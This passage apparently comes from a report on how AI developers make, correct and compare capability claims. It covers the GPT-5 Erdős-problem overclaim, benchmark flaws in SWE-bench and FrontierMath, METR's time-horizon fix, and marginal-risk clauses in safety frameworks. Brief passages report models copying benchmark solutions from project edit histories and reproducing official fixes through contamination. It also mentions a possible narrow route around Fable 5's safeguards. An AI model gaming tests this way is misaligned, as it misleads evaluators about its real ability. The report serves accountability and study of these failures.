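| Deleted post | An OpenAI executive's claim about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems | Nothing at the original address; screenshots and news reports elsewhere |
| Dated changelog | The system card for Mythos Preview | The date and a description of each change, but often not the old wording |
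| Formal retraction | OpenAI's withdrawal of its advice to use SWE-bench Pro | A statement of what the developer no longer stands by, usually on a new page |
| Re-scoring by a benchmark's maker | Epoch AI's second version of FrontierMath | New scores, and the old ones if the maker keeps them online |

A silent edit can make a page more accurate and still mislead, because a reader who remembers the old number can't tell whether the page or their memory is wrong. Forlini could reconstruct OpenAI's edits only because someone had archived the post. Anthropic did better when it corrected its report on the GTG-1002 spies, adding a dated note that gave both the old and new wording on the speed of the attack.

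### Ten problems that were "listed as open"

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed thousands of problems and offered cash for solutions to some of them. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. Bloom marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, so an "open" problem may already have been solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of those had been solved years earlier.

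In October 2025, Sebastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". He joked that it had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by realising that someone else had done so 20 years before. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) reports what followed this accurate remark. Mark Sellke, a mathematician, reported that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten more problems "listed as open", and partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and said that all of them had been open for decades.

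Weil had changed "listed as open" to "previously unsolved", which made a useful search sound like a mathematical breakthrough. The verb "found" added to that impression, since it can mean either discovered or looked up. Bubeck also posted about the results that Friday, and Marcus says in *Erdosgate* that 100,000 people viewed the post.

Bloom answered that Weil's claim was "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that GPT-5 had found references he personally hadn't known about. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Meta's Yann LeCun wrote that OpenAI's people had been "Hoisted by their own GPTards". Weil deleted his post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's post, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*.

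Bubeck also deleted his post and said that people had misunderstood him. Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, didn't believe him. The Decoder made the more precise complaint that Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still chose an ambiguous phrase. His joke the week before had described the literature search correctly in public, which suggests that he wasn't planning to pass it off as original mathematics, but also shows that he knew how to describe it clearly. He later published a long explanation in which he worked through one example and conceded that his posts had "created a lot of unnecessary confusion".

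Some coverage of the correction introduced new errors. Bloom had complained of a "misrepresentation", which puts the fault with OpenAI, but The Decoder quoted the word as "misinterpretation", which would put it with readers. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that GPT-5 had scraped answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". Bloom's account does not support the claim that GPT-5 passed the answers off as its own. He said the model had found papers, including some that an expert who maintained the list had missed. Weil's post would have led readers to overestimate GPT-5, but anyone who saw only the ridicule would have underestimated it.

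Two months later, two hobbyists made nearly the same mistake and handled it better. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of problem 333 on Bloom's site. He and his friend Liam Price had got it from a chatbot. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine reports that Barreto admitted the mistake on the site and asked everyone to search the literature harder. He added that he had now fallen for this twice. Anyone looking up Weil's earlier claim has to rely on other people's screenshots and articles.

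### What the Mythos Preview changelog records

Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and corrected it the next day. On the second page, Anthropic lists four changes:

- It fixed two typos in model names.
- It removed a quotation from the section on noteworthy behaviour, because the words came from Claude Opus 4.6 and not from Mythos Preview.
- It renamed its in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that readers would not confuse it with Epoch AI's public one.
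- It corrected the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report.

The misattributed quotation is a minor error, but for a day it gave readers another model's writing as evidence in a section meant to show what this model is like. The correction to Eleos's findings is potentially more serious. A developer that summarises an outside evaluation controls how most people learn of it, since few readers of such a long card will open the evaluator's own report. Anthropic's explanation suggests that it had worked from an earlier draft, which would make this an ordinary slip between two organisations on a deadline.

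The seriousness of the error is hard to judge from the changelog, because Anthropic gives the numbers of the two sections it changed but neither the old wording nor the new. A reader needs a copy of the April 7 card to tell whether the first version made Eleos sound more reassuring or less. The entry for the quotation also omits the wording, but this matters less because Anthropic explains the cause. Each change is recorded in one line, and a second line quoting the old wording would have made the old copy unnecessary.

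### When the test itself was wrong

Some corrections change the meaning of many companies' claims at once. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and developers routinely cited it in launch posts for about a year and a half. In each task, a model gets a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and hidden tests check the model's fix. To exclude unfair tasks, OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 candidates when it built the set in 2024.

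In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that the screening had not worked well enough. OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

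The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI picked out. It comes to 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up only six points from 74.9% six months earlier, so the faulty problems could have caused the apparent slowdown.

But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning reproduced information about it from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, about each task. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. The flawed tests therefore lowered scores while contamination raised them, and nobody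 can say how much either affected a given model. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

The recommendation lasted five months. By July, the best models' scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that test too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review led by AI agents judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and a separate review by engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and wrote that "we retract our earlier recommendation".

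The top score of 80.3% seems too high given these figures. Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete repairs. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in that group and the engineers put 9.4%. Without those tasks, about 23% to 25% of the benchmark has other flaws, mostly tests or descriptions that would make a correct repair fail. If the tasks with these other flaws were impossible, no model could honestly score above about 77%, so a score of 80.3% means that models passed some of them. Some broken tasks may still be possible if a model guesses what the tests require. Models may also cheat. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

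OpenAI's retraction is unusually plain, and it corrects advice OpenAI had given its competitors, but it did not fully reach OpenAI's older pages. In June 2026, four months after OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, the top of its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) still described the benchmark as one that "more reliably evaluates" models, under a note dating the page's last update to February 2025. Readers who follow a link from an old launch post arrive at that page. By contrast, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the label "Flawed" at the top of the page that carries the scores.

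Epoch AI has had to correct one of its own benchmarks. On May 11, 2026, it posted a warning on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that a review with AI tools had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were right and promised new scores after people had checked them. Epoch AI released the corrected version on June 12. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, so the errors affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

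Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose across the board and the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. Higher scores are what one would expect after correcting an answer key, because a wrong key marks down every model that gets the right answer. For a year and a half, the benchmark had made models look worse at mathematics than they were. Anyone who had cited a low FrontierMath score as proof that AI couldn't do serious mathematics was relying partly on errors in the benchmark. A developer that compares a new model's score on the second version with an old model's score on the first will overstate the new model's improvement, because some of the difference comes from the corrections. Epoch AI keeps the first version online, so readers can at least find out which version a launch post used.

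The ARC Prize Foundation made a much smaller revision. When it launched its puzzle games in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.37%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the April revision of its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Both versions support the abstract's claim that AI systems scored below 1% on games that people can solve completely. But the leading company changed, and the revised paper is still dated March 27, 2026, so two people could cite what looks like the same document and name different leaders.

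In the same paper, the foundation cast doubt on older scores without changing any of them. Its earlier puzzles use coloured grids, which a model receives as grids of numbers. While solving one, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those matches are correct, although nobody had given the model the colour code or told it which benchmark the puzzle came from. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training had included a lot of ARC material. It believes developers have trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, by accident or on purpose. If so, the high scores on the first two ARC tests are real but are weaker evidence of a model's ability to handle something new, which those tests were built to measure.

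### A flatter curve and an old figure for GPT-5

In March 2026, METR found an error in the way it calculated models' time horizons. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, records how long each would take a person, and fits a curve to the results. The model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The software was meant to find the values that best fit the data, but it also penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat (METR, 2026).

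Flatness matters most for the strongest models, which pass the majority of the tasks. Their 50% point lies near the longest tasks in the data, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, the formula gives a horizon of 10.1 hours with β = 0.6 and 12.4 hours with β = 0.55. That is nearly a quarter more, from a change in the curve that would be hard to see on a chart. After METR removed the penalty, the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours and 59 minutes.

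METR then looked at other choices it could have made differently, and some affected the estimate more than the mistake had. Without the publicly available tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just very good at a handful of them. If METR instead assumes that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate falls from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer has to stay flat to account for a few failures on short tasks. The new value is therefore more correct than the old one but still imprecise, as METR acknowledges.

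People look up the scores in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the update log has one sentence for March 3: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." The entry doesn't include any values or the direction of the change. The full explanation followed 17 days later in a separate post.

In May 2026, the FAQ on the same page still gave GPT-5 a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, a figure from METR's first set of tasks. With the larger set it adopted in January, METR had put GPT-5 at 3 hours and 34 minutes, and even if the March fix took off the full 20%, the figure would be 2 hours and 51 minutes. Dividing the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 by the one in the FAQ gives 5.2-fold growth in time horizons between the two models, whereas using figures from the same set of tasks gives between 3.4-fold and 4.2-fold. METR has no reason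 to flatter either company, and it publishes its code and data, yet the old figure remained on its own page. Copies in slide decks, encyclopedias and rivals' launch posts are unlikely to be corrected more reliably.

### Embarrassment and measurable cost

Several people, including the head of a rival laboratory, exposed Weil's claim within hours. This is roughly how reputation is supposed to discipline a company, but it is less clear whether the reputational damage is enough to change what companies do.

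The reports on the Erdős affair describe mockery but don't mention any lost customers or contracts. About eight months later, OpenAI filed confidential papers for a share sale, after a funding round that reportedly valued it at $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Some researchers may still have turned down jobs because of the mistake, and some buyers may have trusted the next announcement less, but any such loss was too small to see against the company's growth. Measuring it would require comparing customers' spending before and after a public correction with spending at a similar company that had made no mistake, and developers don't publish those figures.

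OpenAI handled its next big claim about an Erdős problem differently. In May 2026 it announced that an internal model had disproved his conjecture on unit distances, a question from 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. It published the proof with a companion paper in which nine mathematicians judged its correctness and importance. One of them, Tim Gowers, said he would have recommended it to a leading journal "without any hesitation". OpenAI had a real result to show, and a company with a real result gains from having experts look at it, so the humiliation of October may not explain the change. In September, when OpenAI claimed to have resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, it again spoke to reporters before anyone outside could read the proof, though only hours before.

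Some exaggerations are also much more likely to be exposed than others. Suppose an exaggeration would bring in $10 million of business, and being caught would cost $50 million. It pays if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. For a claim about published mathematics, the chance is close to 100%, so carelessness explains Weil's post better than calculation does. Outsiders might never discover an exaggeration that only the developer can check, such as one about the share of an attack that a model carried out by itself. Reputation therefore deters exaggeration best when people can already check the claim. Rivals strengthen this deterrent because they have the expertise and the motive to object, but they have little motive to object when a developer understates what its model can do. No one called it embarrassing, for example, when Anthropic reported that its research speed-up was less than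 twofold.

Warnings of danger are the hardest case, since a warning may be both sincere and good for business. Curl's Daniel Stenberg thought the hype around Mythos Preview was mostly marketing. The Next Web noted in June that Anthropic and OpenAI had published warnings, released stronger models and filed for share sales within a fortnight, and suggested that the warnings might serve as "reputational insurance". It also gave a charitable reading, that both companies believe the risks are real and want rules that would bind their competitors too. In September, experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk draws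 attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in warfare. Anthropic replied that it has called for regulation for years, and OpenAI replied that it had just paused training of its most advanced models.

A warning can be true even if the company issuing it profits from it. Outside tests later supported some of Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview, especially the part about writing exploits.

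Shares in cybersecurity companies fell in March 2026 after a leak revealed Anthropic's Mythos model. Investors were reacting to what they expected the model to do. The drop is evidence that people act on capability claims, but it can't show how much a false claim harms the company that makes it, because the losses fell on other companies' shareholders and came before anyone had checked the claims.

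A reputation for building dangerous models can also hurt a developer. In June, days after the release of Fable 5, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to it and to Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and the company switched both models off for everyone. Sherwood News reports that officials cited national security, and that Anthropic said the evidence they gave it showed a possible narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. The article links the alarm to Anthropic's own warnings about what Mythos could do. Anthropic may have gained from those warnings, but it could no longer sell either model. This is the clearest measurable cost in any of these episodes, and it did not result from an incorrect claim by Anthropic.

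### What an adequate correction contains

Companies that sell shares or advertise may have legal duties to correct what they have said. A useful correction must include more than the law is likely to require, but none of it is difficult to provide.

A good correction gives both the old value and the new one, so that readers can recognise the old number if they see it elsewhere. It explains the cause, which often points to other mistakes. When Anthropic says that a quotation came from the wrong model, readers can question the other quotations, which they would have little reason to do if it said only "typo". The correction is dated, so that people can tell which of two conflicting documents is newer. It lists the claims that depended on the error, including comparisons and rankings, since the person who made the mistake usually knows best where the number was used. A notice also appears where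 the claim was first published, because old links lead there. If the claim was made in a social media post, the author can leave the post up and attach the correction to it.

With a few more words in its March 3 log entry, METR could have explained that a penalty in the curve fit had made recent 50% estimates up to 20% too high, that Claude Opus 4.6's estimate had fallen from about 14.5 hours to just under 12, and that any growth rate calculated from the earlier values should be recalculated. One sentence under Weil's post would have been enough to explain that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that a website listed as open, and had solved none of them itself.

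## Comparisons with other models and the developer's responsibility

Developers usually compare models to show that theirs is better, but a comparison can also be used to argue that a model is no more dangerous than what people already have. In May 2026, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* called the two models comparable, based on AISI's tests, and noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available. If the two were equally capable, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview provided very little protection.

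### How GPT-5.5 drew level and fell behind

The comparison was accurate for the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which matched GPT-5.5 by succeeding in three of ten attempts on AISI's simulated corporate network. But the newer checkpoint succeeded in six.

Three successes each is also weak evidence that the two models perform equally well. The usual formula for the difference between two scores gives a gap of zero, plus or minus 40 percentage points. To show that two models with 30% success rates are within 10 points of each other, testers would need to make about 160 attempts with each and observe no difference.

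Other tests couldn't separate the models because both were near the maximum score. AISI found that GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest single-skill tasks every time, and solved the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. Mythos Preview solved all six even with the limit. Epoch AI judged about 5% of the descriptions in CyberGym too vague to identify the right flaw, so it treated 95% as a perfect score. It suspects the real maximum is even lower.

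A common model of test scores shows how much a ceiling can hide. It makes the chance of success depend on the gap between a model's ability, a, and the test's difficulty, d:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

An easy test can hide a difference in ability that a harder test would reveal. If two models have abilities of 4 and 6, they score 98.2% and 99.8% on a 40-task test with d = 0, a difference of less than one task. On a test of the same length with d = 5, they score 27% and 73%, a difference of about 18 tasks.

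This is roughly what happened when ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared. Both left room for the best models to improve, and with them in its index, Epoch AI put the April version of Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. But the headline in May was about finding flaws, and the question of which model is better at that is still open. The best models had nearly maxed out every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code.

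### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing two models means subtracting one's score from the other's, so any difference in how they were tested is counted as a difference in ability.

Testers need the version of the model that the claim is about. Its safeguards should be on if the claim concerns public access and off if it concerns a stolen model. The models being compared must also start with the same information, which AISLE's small models and Mythos Preview did not.

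Scores are also comparable only if attempts are counted in the same way. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports its hacking-competition results as pass@12 and the results on its own cyber ranges as pass@16. The AISI scores in Epoch AI's index are averages over single attempts, so GPT-5.5's score on OpenAI's ranges isn't directly comparable to Mythos Preview's score on AISI's ranges.

Giving models the same token limit can favour the weaker one. AISI finds that recent models gain disproportionately from token limits higher than the one on its single-skill tasks. For the corporate network, it plots each model's average progress against the number of tokens used, so readers can compare the models at whatever limit they think an attacker would have.

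### "Others can already do this"

Some sceptics went beyond claiming that the models were equal and pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a cyber catastrophe. This is weak evidence so soon after a release. Even if a release created a 10% chance of catastrophe per year, there would be a 99% chance of getting through any given month without one.

The more serious version of the defence is about marginal risk, which is the risk with the release minus the risk without it:

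marginal risk = P(harm if the developer releases) − P(harm if it doesn't)

The calculation of marginal risk holds other developers' actions fixed. Suppose that developers A and B can each release a model that would help the same attackers. The chance of a serious attack is zero if neither releases its model and 10% if one or both do, because the attackers need only one model. This is full overlap. Given that B releases, A's marginal risk is 10 − 10 = 0 points, and the same is true of B given that A releases, even though the two releases together add 10 points.

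Suppose that one release gives an 8% chance of an attack and two together give 10%, perhaps because a few attackers can get past the safeguards of only one of the models. The second developer then adds 2 percentage points, which may still be a lot. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A 2% chance of $200 billion in damage is an expected loss of $4 billion.

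The figure of 2 points also assumes that most attackers would use either model. If the two models created independent risks of 8% each, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.92², or 15.4%, and the second release would add 7.4 points. Besides showing that a rival's model has a similar score, the developer would have to show that people who could misuse its own model can already get the same help from the rival's.

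"Others will soon do this" is a weaker defence than "others can already". Suppose that making the April version of Mythos Preview public would have created a 10% yearly chance of a serious attack, and that an equally capable public model would have arrived anyway after seven months, Epoch AI's estimate of the lead. The early release would then have added a risk of

1 − 0.9^(7/12) ≈ 6%

before the rival model appeared. Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months gives anything from 2.6% to 10.8%. Uncertainty about a benchmark comparison thus becomes uncertainty about the marginal risk.

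### What the safety frameworks allow

Developers have written comparisons of this kind into their safety policies. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must first "rigorously confirm" this. OpenAI's short public summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes this as applying when a rival "releases" such a system. The framework's own wording is "develop or release", so a model that the rival uses only internally could count, and outsiders would find that much harder to confirm.

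Anthropic's policy changed more. Before February 2026, it committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company may now defend a decision partly by pointing to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

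| Rule | What rivals' conduct can change | Who judges | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, marginal risk | It may lower its safeguards, but must stay "more protective" than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk | OpenAI | An acknowledgement of the change; it must also share information to support its claim to be more protective |
| OpenAI, ordinary release decisions | Its safety group weighs the risk from rivals' models when deciding whether safeguards suffice | The safety group advises and OpenAI's leadership decides, with oversight by a board committee | Its reasoning for major releases, possibly redacted |
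| Anthropic, marginal risk | It may go ahead although the industry-wide risk is high | The chief executive and the officer for the policy; the board and a separate trust must also approve if the argument plays a major role | A comparison with competitors, its role in the decision, the benefits of going ahead, and Anthropic's efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation |
| Anthropic, in the lead | It must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic | Nothing specific to this rule |
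| Anthropic, careful competitors | It must match their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does | Anthropic | Nothing specific to this rule |

In every row, the developer whose duties depend on the condition decides whether it holds. Neither company has to get an outside opinion on the comparison itself, although OpenAI's safety group may seek one and Anthropic sometimes commissions outside reviews of whole risk reports. The GPT-5.5 episode shows that even an honest judgement could easily be wrong. In early May, Anthropic could have cited a government institute's tests to argue that a public model already matched Mythos Preview, but it would have been wrong about the version its partners had.

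OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the rival prevents it from becoming the least careful developer, but it could in principle lower its safeguards to just above that developer's level. OpenAI also requires that the change not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk. How much this limits OpenAI depends on what "meaningfully" means, and OpenAI gives no number. Lower safeguards would meet this requirement with full overlap, but with partial overlap OpenAI would have to decide whether 2 points are meaningful.

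OpenAI protects one of its thresholds from this kind of drift. It judges whether a model significantly helps novices make biological or chemical weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, so rivals' newer models can't make the help look smaller. Without a fixed date, five developers could each add 2 points to the risk left by the one before, raising it by 10 points in total. Measured against the 2021 tools, the fifth model's help would count in full. The cyber threshold has no such date. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks" to cyberattacks, so on a literal reading, a model might not reach it if a rival's model had already removed them.

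Other developers' safety frameworks also take rivals into account. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, reserved its most serious risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If two models could enable the same scenario, neither would uniquely enable it once both were released.

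Anthropic gives the fullest argument for taking rivals into account, which it frames as a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded in February that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the policy's rewrite says that it had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if others didn't make similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone.

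The two cases support part of this argument. A developer that holds back alone prevents nothing with full overlap, but with partial overlap it prevents 2 points of risk, and Anthropic would have to show that its safety research and influence outweigh those 2 points. In both cases the argument holds only if the rival will release. A developer deciding before anyone else has released faces a risk of 10 or 8 points, even if it expects others to release later.

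Anthropic's duty to delay when it leads addresses this, but only in narrow circumstances. It applies when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". For now, a model counts as "highly capable" only if it speeds up AI research twofold, the same threshold that Anthropic said in August it hadn't reached. Mythos Preview's lead in writing exploits therefore didn't trigger the duty. The duty to match careful competitors requires strong evidence that all of them are careful, so if even one is careless, the duty no longer applies.

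Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. For a developer in the full-overlap case, that means reporting both the 10% and the zero. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, notes in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new risk reports assess both overall and marginal risk. Anthropic can redact the public versions, so readers may not see the whole comparison. In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic added a promise to disclose that each redaction exists. It also wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations the policy doesn't list, which leaves the decision with Anthropic.

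These rules matter because safeguards take substantial resources. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. A company with that overhead has a strong reason to notice when a rival doesn't have it. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting its framework that August because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first outlined years earlier. The 2025 competitor clause may therefore not last.

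### Who answers for a shared risk

People disagree about how to divide responsibility when several developers contribute to the same harm. The table shows how four methods divide it in the two cases, with each developer's share in percentage points of risk. Developer A releases first.

| Rule for assigning responsibility | Full overlap: A | Full overlap: B | Partial overlap: A | Partial overlap: B |
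|---|---|---|---|---|
| The difference each makes, taking the other's release as given | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The difference each makes at the moment it releases | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| An equal share of the joint risk | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The whole joint risk for each | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

One position is that a developer is responsible for the risk its own release adds. This fits how people choose, since it's hard to see the point of holding back if doing so would change nothing. But when each developer takes the other's release as given, the shares in the first row add up to only 0 or 4 points of the 10 points of risk the two releases created, so at least 6 points are assigned to neither developer. The result also depends on what the developer treats as fixed. If B releases only because A did, A's decision raises the risk from 0 to 10 in either case. A developer that says "others would do it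 anyway" therefore has to show that its own release isn't one of the others' reasons for releasing.

Another position is that each contributor to a joint harm is responsible, even if its own contribution changed nothing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a case like full overlap, in which two people shoot a third and either shot alone would have been fatal. It would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because of the effects it has together with other acts.

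This position closes the gap, but it needs a rule for dividing the risk. If developers share the risk equally, each share shrinks as more developers join. With ten developers and full overlap, each would be responsible for one point, so a developer could reduce its share by waiting for others to release. Holding each developer responsible for all 10 points avoids this, but the total then exceeds the actual risk. That is acceptable for blame, since two people can both be fully to blame for one death, but awkward for dividing the cost of compensation. Under either rule, B's share is the same whether its release adds 2 points or none, so the position does little to help B decide what to do.

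A third view assigns more responsibility to the first developer to release, because its model sets the baseline against which everyone else measures marginal risk. The second row of the table shows this view, and its shares do add up to 10. However, this view also gives each developer a reason to let someone else go first. That may delay a dangerous release, but once the first model is out, a rival can follow the next day and be responsible for only 2 points or none. If B had its model ready and was only waiting, it is hard to accept that B should get zero points under full overlap.

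It also isn't always clear which developer moved first. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview first, but gave access only to selected partners, so most attackers couldn't use it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, so it set the baseline that mattered to attackers for abilities at the level of the early checkpoint. As far as Epoch AI's index shows, nobody had set a public baseline by June for the stronger exploit-writing of the April version. Anthropic may still have encouraged rivals by announcing that such a model was possible, which would count against it on this view.

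The remaining position ties responsibility to what a developer says. A company that claims an ability nobody else has can't also argue that others would have caused the harm. Its claim implies that the baseline without its model is close to zero, so by its own account its release adds the full 10 or 8 points. The company also knows about the danger and is the only one who can prevent it, which are ordinary reasons to expect more care.

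The duty should end, or at least shrink, when a rival catches up. In the partial-overlap case, A is still responsible for the 8 points it added before the rival caught up, and for at most 2 if it decides again whether to keep the model available. If the claim of uniqueness was false from the start, the release may have added only 2 points or nothing. But the developer released the model believing it would add much more, and one can fault that decision even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

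This view would let a developer escape the higher duty by boasting less. The duty works better if it depends on evidence that the developer is ahead, and the boast is used to prove that the developer knew. Anthropic's rule for when it leads takes this form, although Anthropic weighs the evidence itself.

Different rules suit different purposes. Before releasing a model, a developer needs to estimate how much difference the release would make, what the total risk would be, and how rivals would react. After a harm, the contributor view works better because it doesn't let two companies each use the other's model as an excuse.

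### Unique for customers, ordinary for regulators

A developer could increase sales by telling customers that its model has no equal, and avoid restrictions by telling regulators that the same model adds little to what already exists. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different abilities, versions, dates or rival models.

None of the episodes described so far contains a clear contradiction of this kind. Anthropic called Mythos Preview a "leap" and also said that its scaling policy didn't require it to withhold the model, but the policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic conceded that public models were very good at finding flaws but still claimed a large lead in exploiting them. In its June dispute with the US government over Fable 5, it argued about how well the safeguards held and didn't claim that the model was ordinary. OpenAI made strong claims about Astra in both its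 advertising and its cyber classification.

Anyone looking for a contradiction would have to compare the companies' launch posts with what they write for regulators. Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for regulators. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes the company's scaling policy as voluntary and refers to another framework for compliance with California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework that applies parts of its own policy to legal requirements in California and the European Union.

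Even within one document, the choice of baseline can make a model look exceptional or ordinary. In the system card for Mythos 5, as Epoch AI quotes it, Anthropic wrote that the model scored "far ahead" of Claude Opus 4.8 on cyber tests but "only modestly above" Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, the test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. A partner that already had Mythos Preview gained 7.5 points. For a regulator worried about theft, the relevant baseline is the best model a thief could otherwise use, and if that was Opus 4.8, the gap is 20.1 points.

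## Liability to consumers and investors

A developer that makes a false claim about a model can be liable to its customers, to rivals that lost sales and to investors who bought its shares. Most of this law long predates AI. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the rules on advertising and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces those on what companies tell investors, whatever the company sells. AI-specific statutes add duties to these.

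### The evidence behind an advertisement

The FTC Act bans deceptive practices. To decide whether a claim is deceptive, the FTC works through four steps.

1. It identifies the claim. A claim can be express, like "98% accurate", or implied, like a chart that puts two scores side by side and so suggests that both came from the same test.
2. It asks what a reasonable buyer would take the claim to mean. If the company is addressing a particular group, such as security engineers, the FTC considers an ordinary member of that group.
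3. It asks whether the claim is material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that express claims are.
4. It asks what evidence the company held when it made the claim. An objective claim needs a "reasonable basis", or substantiation, before publication.

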